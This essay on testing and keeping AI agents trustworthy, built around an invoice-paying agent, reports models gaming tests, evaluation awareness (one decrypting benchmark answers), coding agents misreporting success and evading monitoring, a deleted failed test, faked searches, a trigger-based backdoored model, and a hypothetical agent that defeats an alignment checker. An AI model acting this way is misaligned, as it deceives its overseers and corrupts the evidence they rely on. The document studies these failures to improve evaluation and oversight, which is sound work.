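*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. Bloomfield and Rushby would disagree, since they don't accept testing alone.

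### The ladder of model access

Shen describes four levels of access to a model.

| Level | Access | Questions a person can answer | Who has it for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware of the model | None | A supplier who thinks a clerk pays the invoices |
| 1 | Can run it only in limited ways | What do an input and an output look like? | A supplier who sees what happens to its own invoices |
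| 2 | Can run it at will | How well does it perform on any task and data? | The company |
| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its inside | What has it learned, and how does it decide? | Nobody yet |

In this framework, people always trust a model to fulfil some contract. A contract specifies the tasks, the data the model will perform them on, and what counts as success. For the invoice agent, the task is to pay correctly, the data are next year's invoices, and success means at most ten wrong payments in 100,000. The model's trustworthiness is the probability that it will succeed, given the evidence about its behaviour.

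In this argument, success depends only on what the model does. Someone with level 2 access can run the model on any data and measure its performance on any task, so they can find out whether it fulfils the contract. Level 3 adds only a view of the model's internals, so interpretability is not necessary.

Shen argues that interpretability is not sufficient, though the argument falls short of a proof. Reading the code can be enough for a simple program, but for many real problems theory has to be tested in practice, as it is in drug trials. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

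The claim of sufficiency is valid, but mostly because of how Shen defines the terms. Nobody can run a model on every possible email, so testers have to choose a sample, and the sample may miss the emails that matter. The model Ball and colleagues built is an extreme case, since a company could test it for years without producing one of the puzzles that trigger it. Shen concedes that "enormous effort" may be needed in practice.

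Shen also assumes that a model is a fixed function, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input and random numbers. This is true of a stored file of weights, but a company that rents a model doesn't control the random numbers, and the vendor may replace the model without much notice. If the agent keeps notes on suppliers, its input includes those notes, so the same invoice may get a different response in June than in March.

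Finding the right test data is also difficult, because next year's invoices do not exist yet. Shen prefers tests on data from the contract and warns against generalizing too freely from other data. Researchers made this mistake with early medical models when they tested a model on one hospital's patients and concluded that it would work at another.

The containment proof described earlier holds for any model, so it is an exception to the claim that running the model is necessary. But its guarantee is about the system's payments, while Shen is writing about the model's behaviour.

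Shen accepts that interpretability can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In one of the paper's examples, analysing an image classifier shows that it relies on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so it will probably make mistakes on pictures of spoons without sauce. Testers could have discovered this by running the model, but only if they had thought to try spoons. The strength of Shen's conclusion therefore depends on how many runs it takes to find a failure.

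### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the company tests the system on n invoices and finds no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

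p ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were any higher than this, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. (This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. To say that, the company would also need a view about which rates were likely before the test.)

A bound of one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without an error, or 75 working days of invoices. Running the trials takes little computing, and most of the work is determining the right payment for each invoice. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of a clerk's work.

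The system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If its rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. After one failure, the company would need about 47,000 trials in total to show that the failure rate is below the same limit with the same confidence. If the developers fix the fault instead, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count of trials restarts at zero.

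The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which invoices usually aren't. Suppose the 30,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers, 100 from each, and each supplier always uses its own template. An agent that reads a template correctly once will probably do so again. If the correlation between results for the same supplier is 0.5, then by the formula given earlier for groups of judges, each supplier's 100 invoices count as about two independent trials. The whole test is then equivalent to roughly 600 independent trials, and the bound is about one in 200.

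The calculation also fails for fraud, because a failure rate applies to invoices that arrive by chance, and a fraudster who finds an email that works will send it again. The company should treat deliberate attacks as a separate problem and rely on tests in which people try to break the system and on limits like the payment rule.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take 340 years.

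Two papers made this point about software in 1993, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini also gave a result that is easier to remember. Suppose engineers have no idea beforehand what the failure rate λ is, and treat all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

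t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of doing so for another year, if the record is all anyone knows about it. To be confident of a billion hours without failure, engineers would need either a far longer record or some other reason to expect reliability.

If two redundant programs each fail about once in 32,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could show the first rate by testing 1,000 copies for about four days. But to claim the second, they would also have to show that the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could test for that at such low rates. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already given engineers a reason to doubt that programs fail independently.

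The invoice company can avoid most of this problem. It can test whether the rate of ordinary errors is as low as one in 10,000, because a language model processes invoices much faster than they arrive. A loss of £2 million has to be far rarer than that, and no feasible test could show such a low rate. The company should prevent such a loss through design, for example by limiting the balance of the account that the agent pays from.

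### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test that finds no failures can still show how likely each query was to cause one. An agent may pay two invoices correctly even though it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the first wrong and a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the second wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this difference. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by running the query many times or, for a specific bad output, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word.

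The forecaster then measures how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. On a suitable logarithmic plot, the largest values fall close to a straight line, and the forecaster extends that line to the number of queries expected in use.

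Suppose that the worst invoice in a sample of 100 has a 1 in 10⁹ chance of causing a wrong payment, the worst in 1,000 a 1 in 10⁶ chance, and the worst in 10,000 a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third each time. If that continues, it will be about 2.7 for a year's 100,000 invoices, so the worst of them will have about a 1 in 460 chance of causing a wrong payment. The test would probably have contained no wrong payments.

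The paper reports that such forecasts worked for several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble future ones and reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. The paper suggests that drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release may ensure the resemblance, but the forecasts can't cover a type of fraud that nobody has invented yet. For the smallest probabilities, the method also needs more than ordinary level 2 access. A company can't measure a one-in-a-billion chance by repeating a query, so it needs word probabilities, which some vendors don't reveal.

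OpenAI tried a more direct approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies, used those rates as forecasts, and measured the same rates in real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

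The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for tests made of difficult prompts. However, the simulation did no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, mainly because many rates did.

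The worst forecast was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that with identical software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

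A company could use the same method by replaying last quarter's emails to a new version of its agent, with the agent disconnected from the bank. This would be good for finding common errors but would probably miss very rare ones. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Rewording the same request

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) tested whether nine models would make the same decision when only the wording changed. In each of its three scenarios, an agent has to choose between two defensible actions. In one, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak but has been instructed to wait for legal review, although waiting may cause harm. The other two concern selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about a bank's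 data policy.

Each scenario had five wordings with the same facts and numbers, and five levels of stakes. The researchers ran every combination 100 times on each of nine models and recorded how often the model took a given action. With the stakes held fixed, rewording changed this rate by up to 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. The largest change was 46 points for Mistral Large 2512, the most stable model by this measure, and more than 50 for each of the other eight.

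An average score can hide such gaps. Suppose the company tests two agents on a supplier's request for full payment after a partial delivery, using five wordings. The first agent pays in 20% of runs whatever the wording. The second always pays when the request uses one particular wording and never pays otherwise. Both average 20%, but a fraudster who finds that wording will get money from the second agent every time. A tester who tried only one of the other four wordings on the second agent would record no wrong payments in 100 runs, and would conclude from the 3/n rule that the rate was below 3%.

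The stability score in the study separates the two agents. For five wordings it is

S = 1 − √(V / 0.30),

where V is the variance between the wordings' rates, minus the amount that chance would produce, averaged over the levels of stakes. The largest value V can take is 0.30. The first agent would score about 1 and the second about 0.19.

A stable agent can still make bad decisions. One that paid every fraudulent invoice would get a perfect stability score. In the bank scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 usually did not, yet they had almost the same overall score on the study's four measures, which include stability. A stability test shows whether a result for one wording is evidence about results for other wordings, which an average score can't show.

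Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents may not be the kind of thing that alignment can apply to. Three scripted dilemmas seem too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as several of the models were no longer among the leaders by then. Models may also be less stable on dilemmas than on questions with a right answer. The case for testing several wordings is much stronger, because it takes little effort and the results differed so much between wordings. Results also varied between scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall score of 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the bank question, so a company should not assume that an agent that handles refunds well will also handle invoices well.

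### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that this has made reliable testing before release harder.

Traditional tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each type of traditional test as tests. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. Simulated conversations were much harder to recognise. The model classed only 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. These figures measure what the model can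 detect when asked, and it may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise.

Recognising a test can also help a model find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

If an agent can recognise tests, the bound from the 3/n rule could be much weaker. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Then only about 300 of the 30,000 clean trials are evidence about real use, so the bound is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. The company can't pick out those 300 trials or even know that there are so few.

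Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, mostly show models becoming more aware that they are being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. In its card for Mythos 5 that month, the company added that such awareness does not always appear in the model's text. For Mythos 5.2 in November, it used interpretability tools to look for internal signs of awareness, and judged that these signs had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety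 tests*).

cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little idea of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Other evidence on this is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that suppressing awareness makes covert harmful behaviour more common and that adding it has the opposite effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

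In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured had a large effect, which went in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

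These results may be compatible. A model that recognises a test for cheating may avoid cheating, while one that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning. A company cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed safety margin to the results, because it doesn't know whether they make the model look safer or less safe than it is. It has to make the test harder to distinguish from real work.

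### Testing the whole system

The company should test the system it will actually use, with the same model version, instructions, tools, payment rule, monitor and clerks. Even minor settings can change how a model behaves. Libert and colleagues varied temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, in a scenario that tempts an agent to trade on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 traded on it in 5.3% of runs at the lowest temperature and 53.3% at a moderate one.

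Developers' published results often cover something narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on difficult requests with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. These tests help developers compare models, but the company can't use them to predict how many wrong payments will leave its bank, because they leave out most of what would stop those payments. The card also says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

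To test the agent under realistic conditions, the company can have it process live invoices alongside the clerks for several months, while only the clerks' payments go out. Real invoices contain none of the signs of a test, such as a supplier called "Test Ltd". The payment software must respond to the agent exactly as it would in use, including with refusals and delays. Several copies of the agent should run together with their usual shared log, since Vaid's experiments showed how differently agents can behave in a group.

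Most days in such a trial will be uneventful, so testers should also create faults on purpose. They can have the warehouse record a delivery before anyone has counted it, delay the ledger, or switch off the monitor and see whether payments stop. Unexpected tool failures deserve particular attention because, as Williams and colleagues note, they often lead models to misbehave.

Planted errors are also the quickest way to measure the monitor. If 100 wrong payments a year get past the payment rule, the company would need two years to collect 200, but it can plant 200 in a few weeks. If the monitor flags 190 of those, its true detection rate is probably between 91% and 98%, at least for errors like the planted ones. Some planted errors should reach the clerks without warning, to test whether the clerks have begun to approve flagged payments out of habit. The company has to block the planted payments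 at the last step. These tests still can't measure how well the monitor catches kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

Data from operation can reveal misaligned behavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% had severe cases of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% had severe cases of it evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete, so the user might never have noticed the missing test.

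The invoice company has a similar problem. Suppliers complain when it pays them too little but seldom when it pays too much, so counting complaints would make the agent look more accurate than it is. A random audit avoids this. If clerks recheck 3,000 payments a year and find no errors, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. After ten such years the company would have its 30,000 clean trials, but only if it ran the same system throughout.

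## Keeping the design stable so that experience counts

Airlines already have the kind of record that the invoice company would need ten years to collect. Manufacturers sell thousands of nearly identical jetliners, and airlines often fly them for 20 hours a day, so engineers can eventually count a type's failures instead of predicting them. The counts have mostly matched what regulators predicted before the aircraft entered service. This is surprising because no feasible test could have shown such low failure rates. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that regulators get their predictions right by a different method from the one they describe.

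### How regulators know that a new jetliner is safe

Officially, the US Federal Aviation Administration relies on tests of an aircraft's parts and on calculations of how likely a part and its backups are to fail together. Downer doubts both. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting a bird, testers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and at what speed. The calculations have similar problems. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that hits one with its left engine is more likely to hit another with its right. Small errors of this kind hardly matter for most machines, but they can undermine a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

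According to Downer, regulators actually rely on the service history of earlier aircraft. They look at how often those aircraft failed, satisfy themselves that the changes in the new type will not make failures more common, and assume that it will be about as reliable.

This works only because new jetliners differ little from earlier ones. Downer calls the industry's reluctance to change "design stability". Electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

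A stable design also preserves what engineers learn from accidents. Downer calls this learning "recursive practice", a term he takes from Edward Constant. After the loss of two De Havilland Comets in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the rectangular windows caused cracks at their corners, which pressure tests had missed. Airliners now have rounded windows. Most lessons are narrower. For example, engineers may learn how metal weakens around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, but that knowledge is useless if the next aircraft has no such rivets.

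A stable design and a long record are enough for engineers to predict an aircraft's reliability, even if it is poor. To make the aircraft more reliable, they also have to learn from its failures.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required many other design changes. It needed a new wing shape, which made it land at a steep angle, so it also needed unusual landing gear and a nose that moved to let the pilots see the runway. It needed special alloys to withstand the heat. Much of what engineers had learned from other airliners did not apply to it.

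Concorde flew too little to justify its reputation for safety. It crashed only once in 27 years, but only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, while the Boeing 737 made thousands of times as many. Even if Concorde had never crashed, the 3/n rule would only let us conclude that its crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights. Downer concludes that it was roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, though one crash is too few to support a precise ratio. The Soviet equivalent, the Tupolev Tu-144, did worse, making only 55 passenger flights and crashing twice in its lifetime.

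Nuclear engineers have even less experience to draw on. The world had about 400 working reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run since the start of the nuclear age without an accident, their record would be about ten times too short to show the reliability that US regulators require. The reactors also differ in how they work, their generation, and how their builders adapted them to each site.

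After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts stressed that those designs differed from reactors elsewhere. Downer points out that if accidents in other designs don't count as evidence about a reactor's safety, neither do the years those designs ran without an accident. Likewise, an AI vendor that dismisses an incident because it involved last year's model cannot cite that model's good record as evidence that this year's model is safe.

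### When a small change is not small

A manufacturer that gets easier approval for small changes has a reason to describe a change as small. According to the University of Michigan's *Boeing 737 MAX*, the MAX was approved on the assumption that it was largely the same as earlier 737s. But it had larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward because the 737 sits so low. This made the aircraft tend to pitch up at certain stages of flight, so Boeing added software to correct it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

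Regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications", but they can never perfectly define a light modification, as Downer notes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. He thinks safety therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's judgement and culture.

Version numbers are an unreliable guide to how much an AI model has changed. In peralice's small experiment, a one-line mention of a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 but barely affected Fable 5.1. A company that had tested only Fable 5.1 would not have expected the reduction.

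### What a stable AI system requires

To keep its payment system stable, the invoice company needs what engineers call change control. It has to list everything that can change the agent's behaviour, including the model version, instructions, tools and framework. Someone then has to approve each change to a listed item, test the result, and keep the previous version ready in case the change goes wrong.

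The model is the hardest part of the design to keep fixed. If the company can download the weights, it can store the file and control every change to it. If it rents the model, it depends on the vendor, so the contract should name a version and require notice before the vendor withdraws that version. The company should also check for unannounced changes. For example, it could give the agent the same 1,000 old invoices every night. If about five answers usually differ from the night before, and one night 40 do, something has probably changed.

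If an agent keeps notes on suppliers, its behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. The company could start the agent each day with the same approved notes and treat any permanent addition as a change to the design.

Repairs need testing too. Suppose staff tell the agent to query unusual delivery charges, and it begins to query every foreign invoice. If they retest only the invoice that prompted the repair, they will miss this.

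Learning from incidents is harder with an opaque model, because investigators may find nothing inside it as clear as a crack at the corner of a window. They can still find causes in the rest of the system, such as the warehouse software that marked deliveries complete too early. The company can then change the payment software to allow for such errors and add each incident to its permanent tests.

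Some of these lessons last longer than the ones engineers learn from aircraft. A rule in the payment software works with any model, so it still applies after the vendor replaces the model that made the mistake. An instruction that stopped one model from making the mistake may not work on the next, so the company should put lessons into ordinary code where it can.

### Getting approval for changes in advance

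The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. Applying for each change would be slow for AI that the manufacturer retrains often. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

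In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks, individually and together. The changes should be few and specific, such as retraining a model to accept images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer has to set the pass marks beforehand and keep the test data separate from the training data. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, it must record the failure and abandon the change.

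The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, because small declines add up. Suppose the invoice company accepts any update that raises the rate of wrong payments by no more than a tenth over the previous version's. An agent that starts with five wrong payments in 100,000 could exceed the limit of ten after eight such updates.

Changes outside the plan can still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The scheme therefore suits manufacturers that control their own models, because a manufacturer that builds on another company's language model can't describe changes the other company has not yet decided to make.

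The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency holds that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. It asks how they could detect and respond to a vendor's updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and MedTech Dive reports that no device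 on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, takes a stricter approach. Its guidance on machine learning has so far covered models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, so a system that kept learning in flight would fall outside it. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA also expects developers to control a system's configuration, monitor its performance and declare the conditions in which it will operate. Freezing a model keeps its record relevant while it stays in service, but the next model may be too different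 for that record to apply.

### How much of the old record still counts

Jetliner manufacturers have refined the same basic design for about seventy years. Anthropic published safety reports on Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, with Mythos 5.1 in between. If the invoice company changed models every five months and audited 3,000 payments a year, it would check about 1,250 payments on each model. Even if all of them were correct, the company could conclude only that the model's failure rate was below about one in 400.

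The company does not have to discard the old record entirely. The new version can make a wrong payment in only two ways. Either the old version would have made the same wrong payment, or the two versions differ and the new one is wrong. Therefore

P(new version wrong) ≤ P(old version wrong) + P(versions differ and new version wrong).

Suppose the old version has made 30,000 checked payments without an error, so its failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. The company now runs both versions on last year's 100,000 invoices, with no connection to the bank, and software finds 500 invoices on which they differ. Clerks need to check only those, which takes about 83 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 5,000 hours for 30,000 new checks. If the new version is right on all 500, the last term is below 3 in 100,000, and the new version's failure rate is below 1.3 in 10,000. (Each of the two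 bounds has 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90%.)

This is slightly above the company's limit, and each further replacement would add another term, so the company still needs some new checks. The method also saves much less work when the versions differ a lot. If they disagreed on a fifth of the invoices, the clerks would have to check 20,000.

Old invoices are a poor test of how a new version will handle fraud, because nobody wrote them to deceive that version. Two versions could agree on every invoice from last year and still respond differently to a fraudster's email next week. Other kinds of evidence about the old version apply to the new one to different degrees.

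| Evidence collected with the old version | How much carries over | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that payments follow the payment rule | All of it | The proof holds for any model |
| Clean record on ordinary invoices | Most, if the versions rarely differ | Clerks can check the differences |
| The monitor's detection rate | Some | The new version may make errors that the monitor misses |
| Failed attacks by testers | Very little | A wording that failed before may now work |

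If a company expects to replace its model often, it should therefore rely as much as possible on the parts of the system it can keep unchanged, such as the payment rule.

### A million tasks a day

AI vendors could reply that their products gain experience much faster than aircraft do. An unchanged model that performs a million tasks a day would complete 30 million in a month, and in five months it would complete 3,000 times as many tasks as Concorde made flights. By the 3/n rule, a month without a failure would put the model's failure rate below about one in 10 million per task. Engineers would also learn quickly, because a fault that affects one task in 10 million would appear about every ten days.

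This is probably the best reason to think that experience can count even when vendors replace models within months. But it depends on people noticing the failures. Nobody overlooks the loss of an airliner, whereas a user may never discover that a coding agent deleted a failed test and reported success. If people notice only a share q of failures, then n tasks without a reported failure give a bound of

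3 / (qn).

If they notice one failure in a thousand, the bound from 30 million tasks is one in 10,000 instead of one in 10 million.

The tasks in the record also have to resemble future ones. If one task in a thousand is paying an invoice, the month's record includes only 30,000 invoices. If people again notice one failure in a thousand, the upper bound on the failure rate for invoices is one in ten, which is useless. Customers also give the model different tools and instructions, so the vendor's record covers many different systems, much as an engine's record can cover different aircraft.

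Random checks would solve part of this problem. If a vendor had experts examine 1,000 randomly chosen invoice tasks a day, with the customers' permission, it would have 30,000 checked tasks in a month. If all were correct, the bound on the error rate would be one in 10,000. That is a thousand times weaker than the one in 10 million, but much easier to believe because it would not depend on anyone complaining.

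### The costs of standing still

A frozen model keeps its known faults, and fraudsters can go on exploiting them until the company changes something. Aviation regulators act on dangerous faults even when that means changing a stable design. After Concorde's crash, they grounded the fleet for more than a year until engineers had modified the aircraft. The company should likewise fix security flaws in the agent's software promptly, even though each fix is a change that needs testing.

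The agent's environment changes even when the agent does not. Downer mentions that the US Army's reliability data for its rifles became much less useful in Vietnam, partly because of the humidity. The invoice agent will similarly encounter new suppliers, templates and frauds. If the company replaces 15% of its suppliers each year, after three years about 39% of them will not have been in the original test. The company has to add a sample of recent invoices to the tests every few months, or the agent's record will no longer reflect the company's current business.

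Waiting also means doing without better models. If a new version would make 10 wrong payments a year and the old one makes 100, each year of delay means 90 avoidable errors for the monitor and the clerks to catch. The company can avoid some of these errors by doing what airliner manufacturers do when they let air forces try new technology first. It could wait a few months while other businesses use the new version, then give it 20 invoices a day, none above £500. It could lose at most £10,000 a day, and clerks could check every payment. After three months the company would have about 1,260 checked payments, enough to reveal common faults but far too few to show a failure rate of one in 10,000.

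## Managed alignment: correcting behaviour continually

Suppose the trial of the new version shows that the agent pays suppliers early whenever their emails sound urgent, although company policy is to pay on the due date. The payment rule doesn't cover timing, so it allows this, but the agent still isn't doing what the company wants.

Managed alignment treats alignment as ongoing maintenance, like keeping rust off a bridge. Many people instead treat it as a problem to solve once, after which developers could verify the result. Großmann cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example, a research group that wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

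### The correction loop

For the early payments, one round of correction might go as follows:

1. State the target. The agent should pay on the due date, unless paying early earns a discount of at least 2%.
2. Observe behaviour. Clerks recheck a random sample of 3,000 payments.
3. Find deviations. The agent paid 60 of the 3,000 early for no discount, which suggests about 2,000 such payments a year. Most followed an email containing the word "urgent".
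4. Correct the cause. The company can change the agent's instructions, retrain the model if it has the weights, or make the payment software hold each payment until it is due.
5. Test again, on the invoices that revealed the fault, on new ones like them, and on unrelated ones in case the correction has caused a new fault.
6. Decide whether to release the corrected version, try another correction or go back to the old version.

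Every correction is also a change to the design, so it has to go through change control.

Setting the target can be the hardest part. Großmann argues that people should set it before they see the results, because otherwise they can call any bad outcome "unintended" and blame misalignment. If the agent pays a supplier on time and the supplier goes bankrupt a week later without having replaced the goods, the company has lost money, but the agent followed the target. Targets also conflict, and they change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. If the agent pays punctually for two years, suppliers may come to depend on it, and the company may begin to see a late payment as a broken promise.

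The loop has no natural end, because new suppliers, frauds and model versions bring new faults. Suppose *a* new faults appear each month, the company fixes a share *c* of the existing ones, and each fix creates *b* new faults on average. If *b* is below 1, the number of faults settles at

a / (c(1 − b)).

If an agent develops ten new faults a month, staff fix a quarter of its existing faults each month, and every five fixes create one new fault, the number of faults settles at 50. Fixing faults twice as fast would halve that number. If every fix created another fault, the number would keep growing however hard the staff worked.

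### Why no checker works for every AI system

Some researchers think maintenance is the only option, because verification is mathematically impossible. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to prove that perfect alignment is unattainable. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

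Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the link to alignment most clearly. Suppose someone has written a checker that reads the code of any AI system and always reports correctly whether it is aligned. An opponent can then build an agent that works like this:

1. It contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the agent's own code.
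2. If the checker reports that the agent is aligned, the agent pays a fraudster.
3. If the checker reports that the agent is misaligned, the agent pays every invoice correctly.

Whatever the checker reports about this agent is wrong, so no checker can be right about all agents. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none do.

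In *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give a proof about whether an agent's outputs eventually settle down. They describe an agent that simulates another program. Its outputs become constant if that program stops, and keep changing if it never does. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent settles could therefore solve the halting problem. The proof seems sound, but settling is a different property from alignment. An agent can settle on harmful behaviour, such as always paying the same fraudster, and an agent that never settles can be harmless, such as one that alternates forever between "Dear Sir" and "Hello".

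Großmann adds that verification can be hard even when it is possible. For a common kind of neural network, checking simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann also cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that no finite number of observations can generally certify alignment when the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

### What the impossibility results leave open

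These are all worst-case results about large classes of systems, but a company needs a guarantee about only one system. For some systems, this is easy. If an agent sends every invoice to a clerk, anyone can verify from its code that it never pays a fraudster. The results also show only that no method can sort all the aligned agents from all the misaligned ones, not that every capable agent is misaligned. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conflate the two claims when they call misalignment inevitable.

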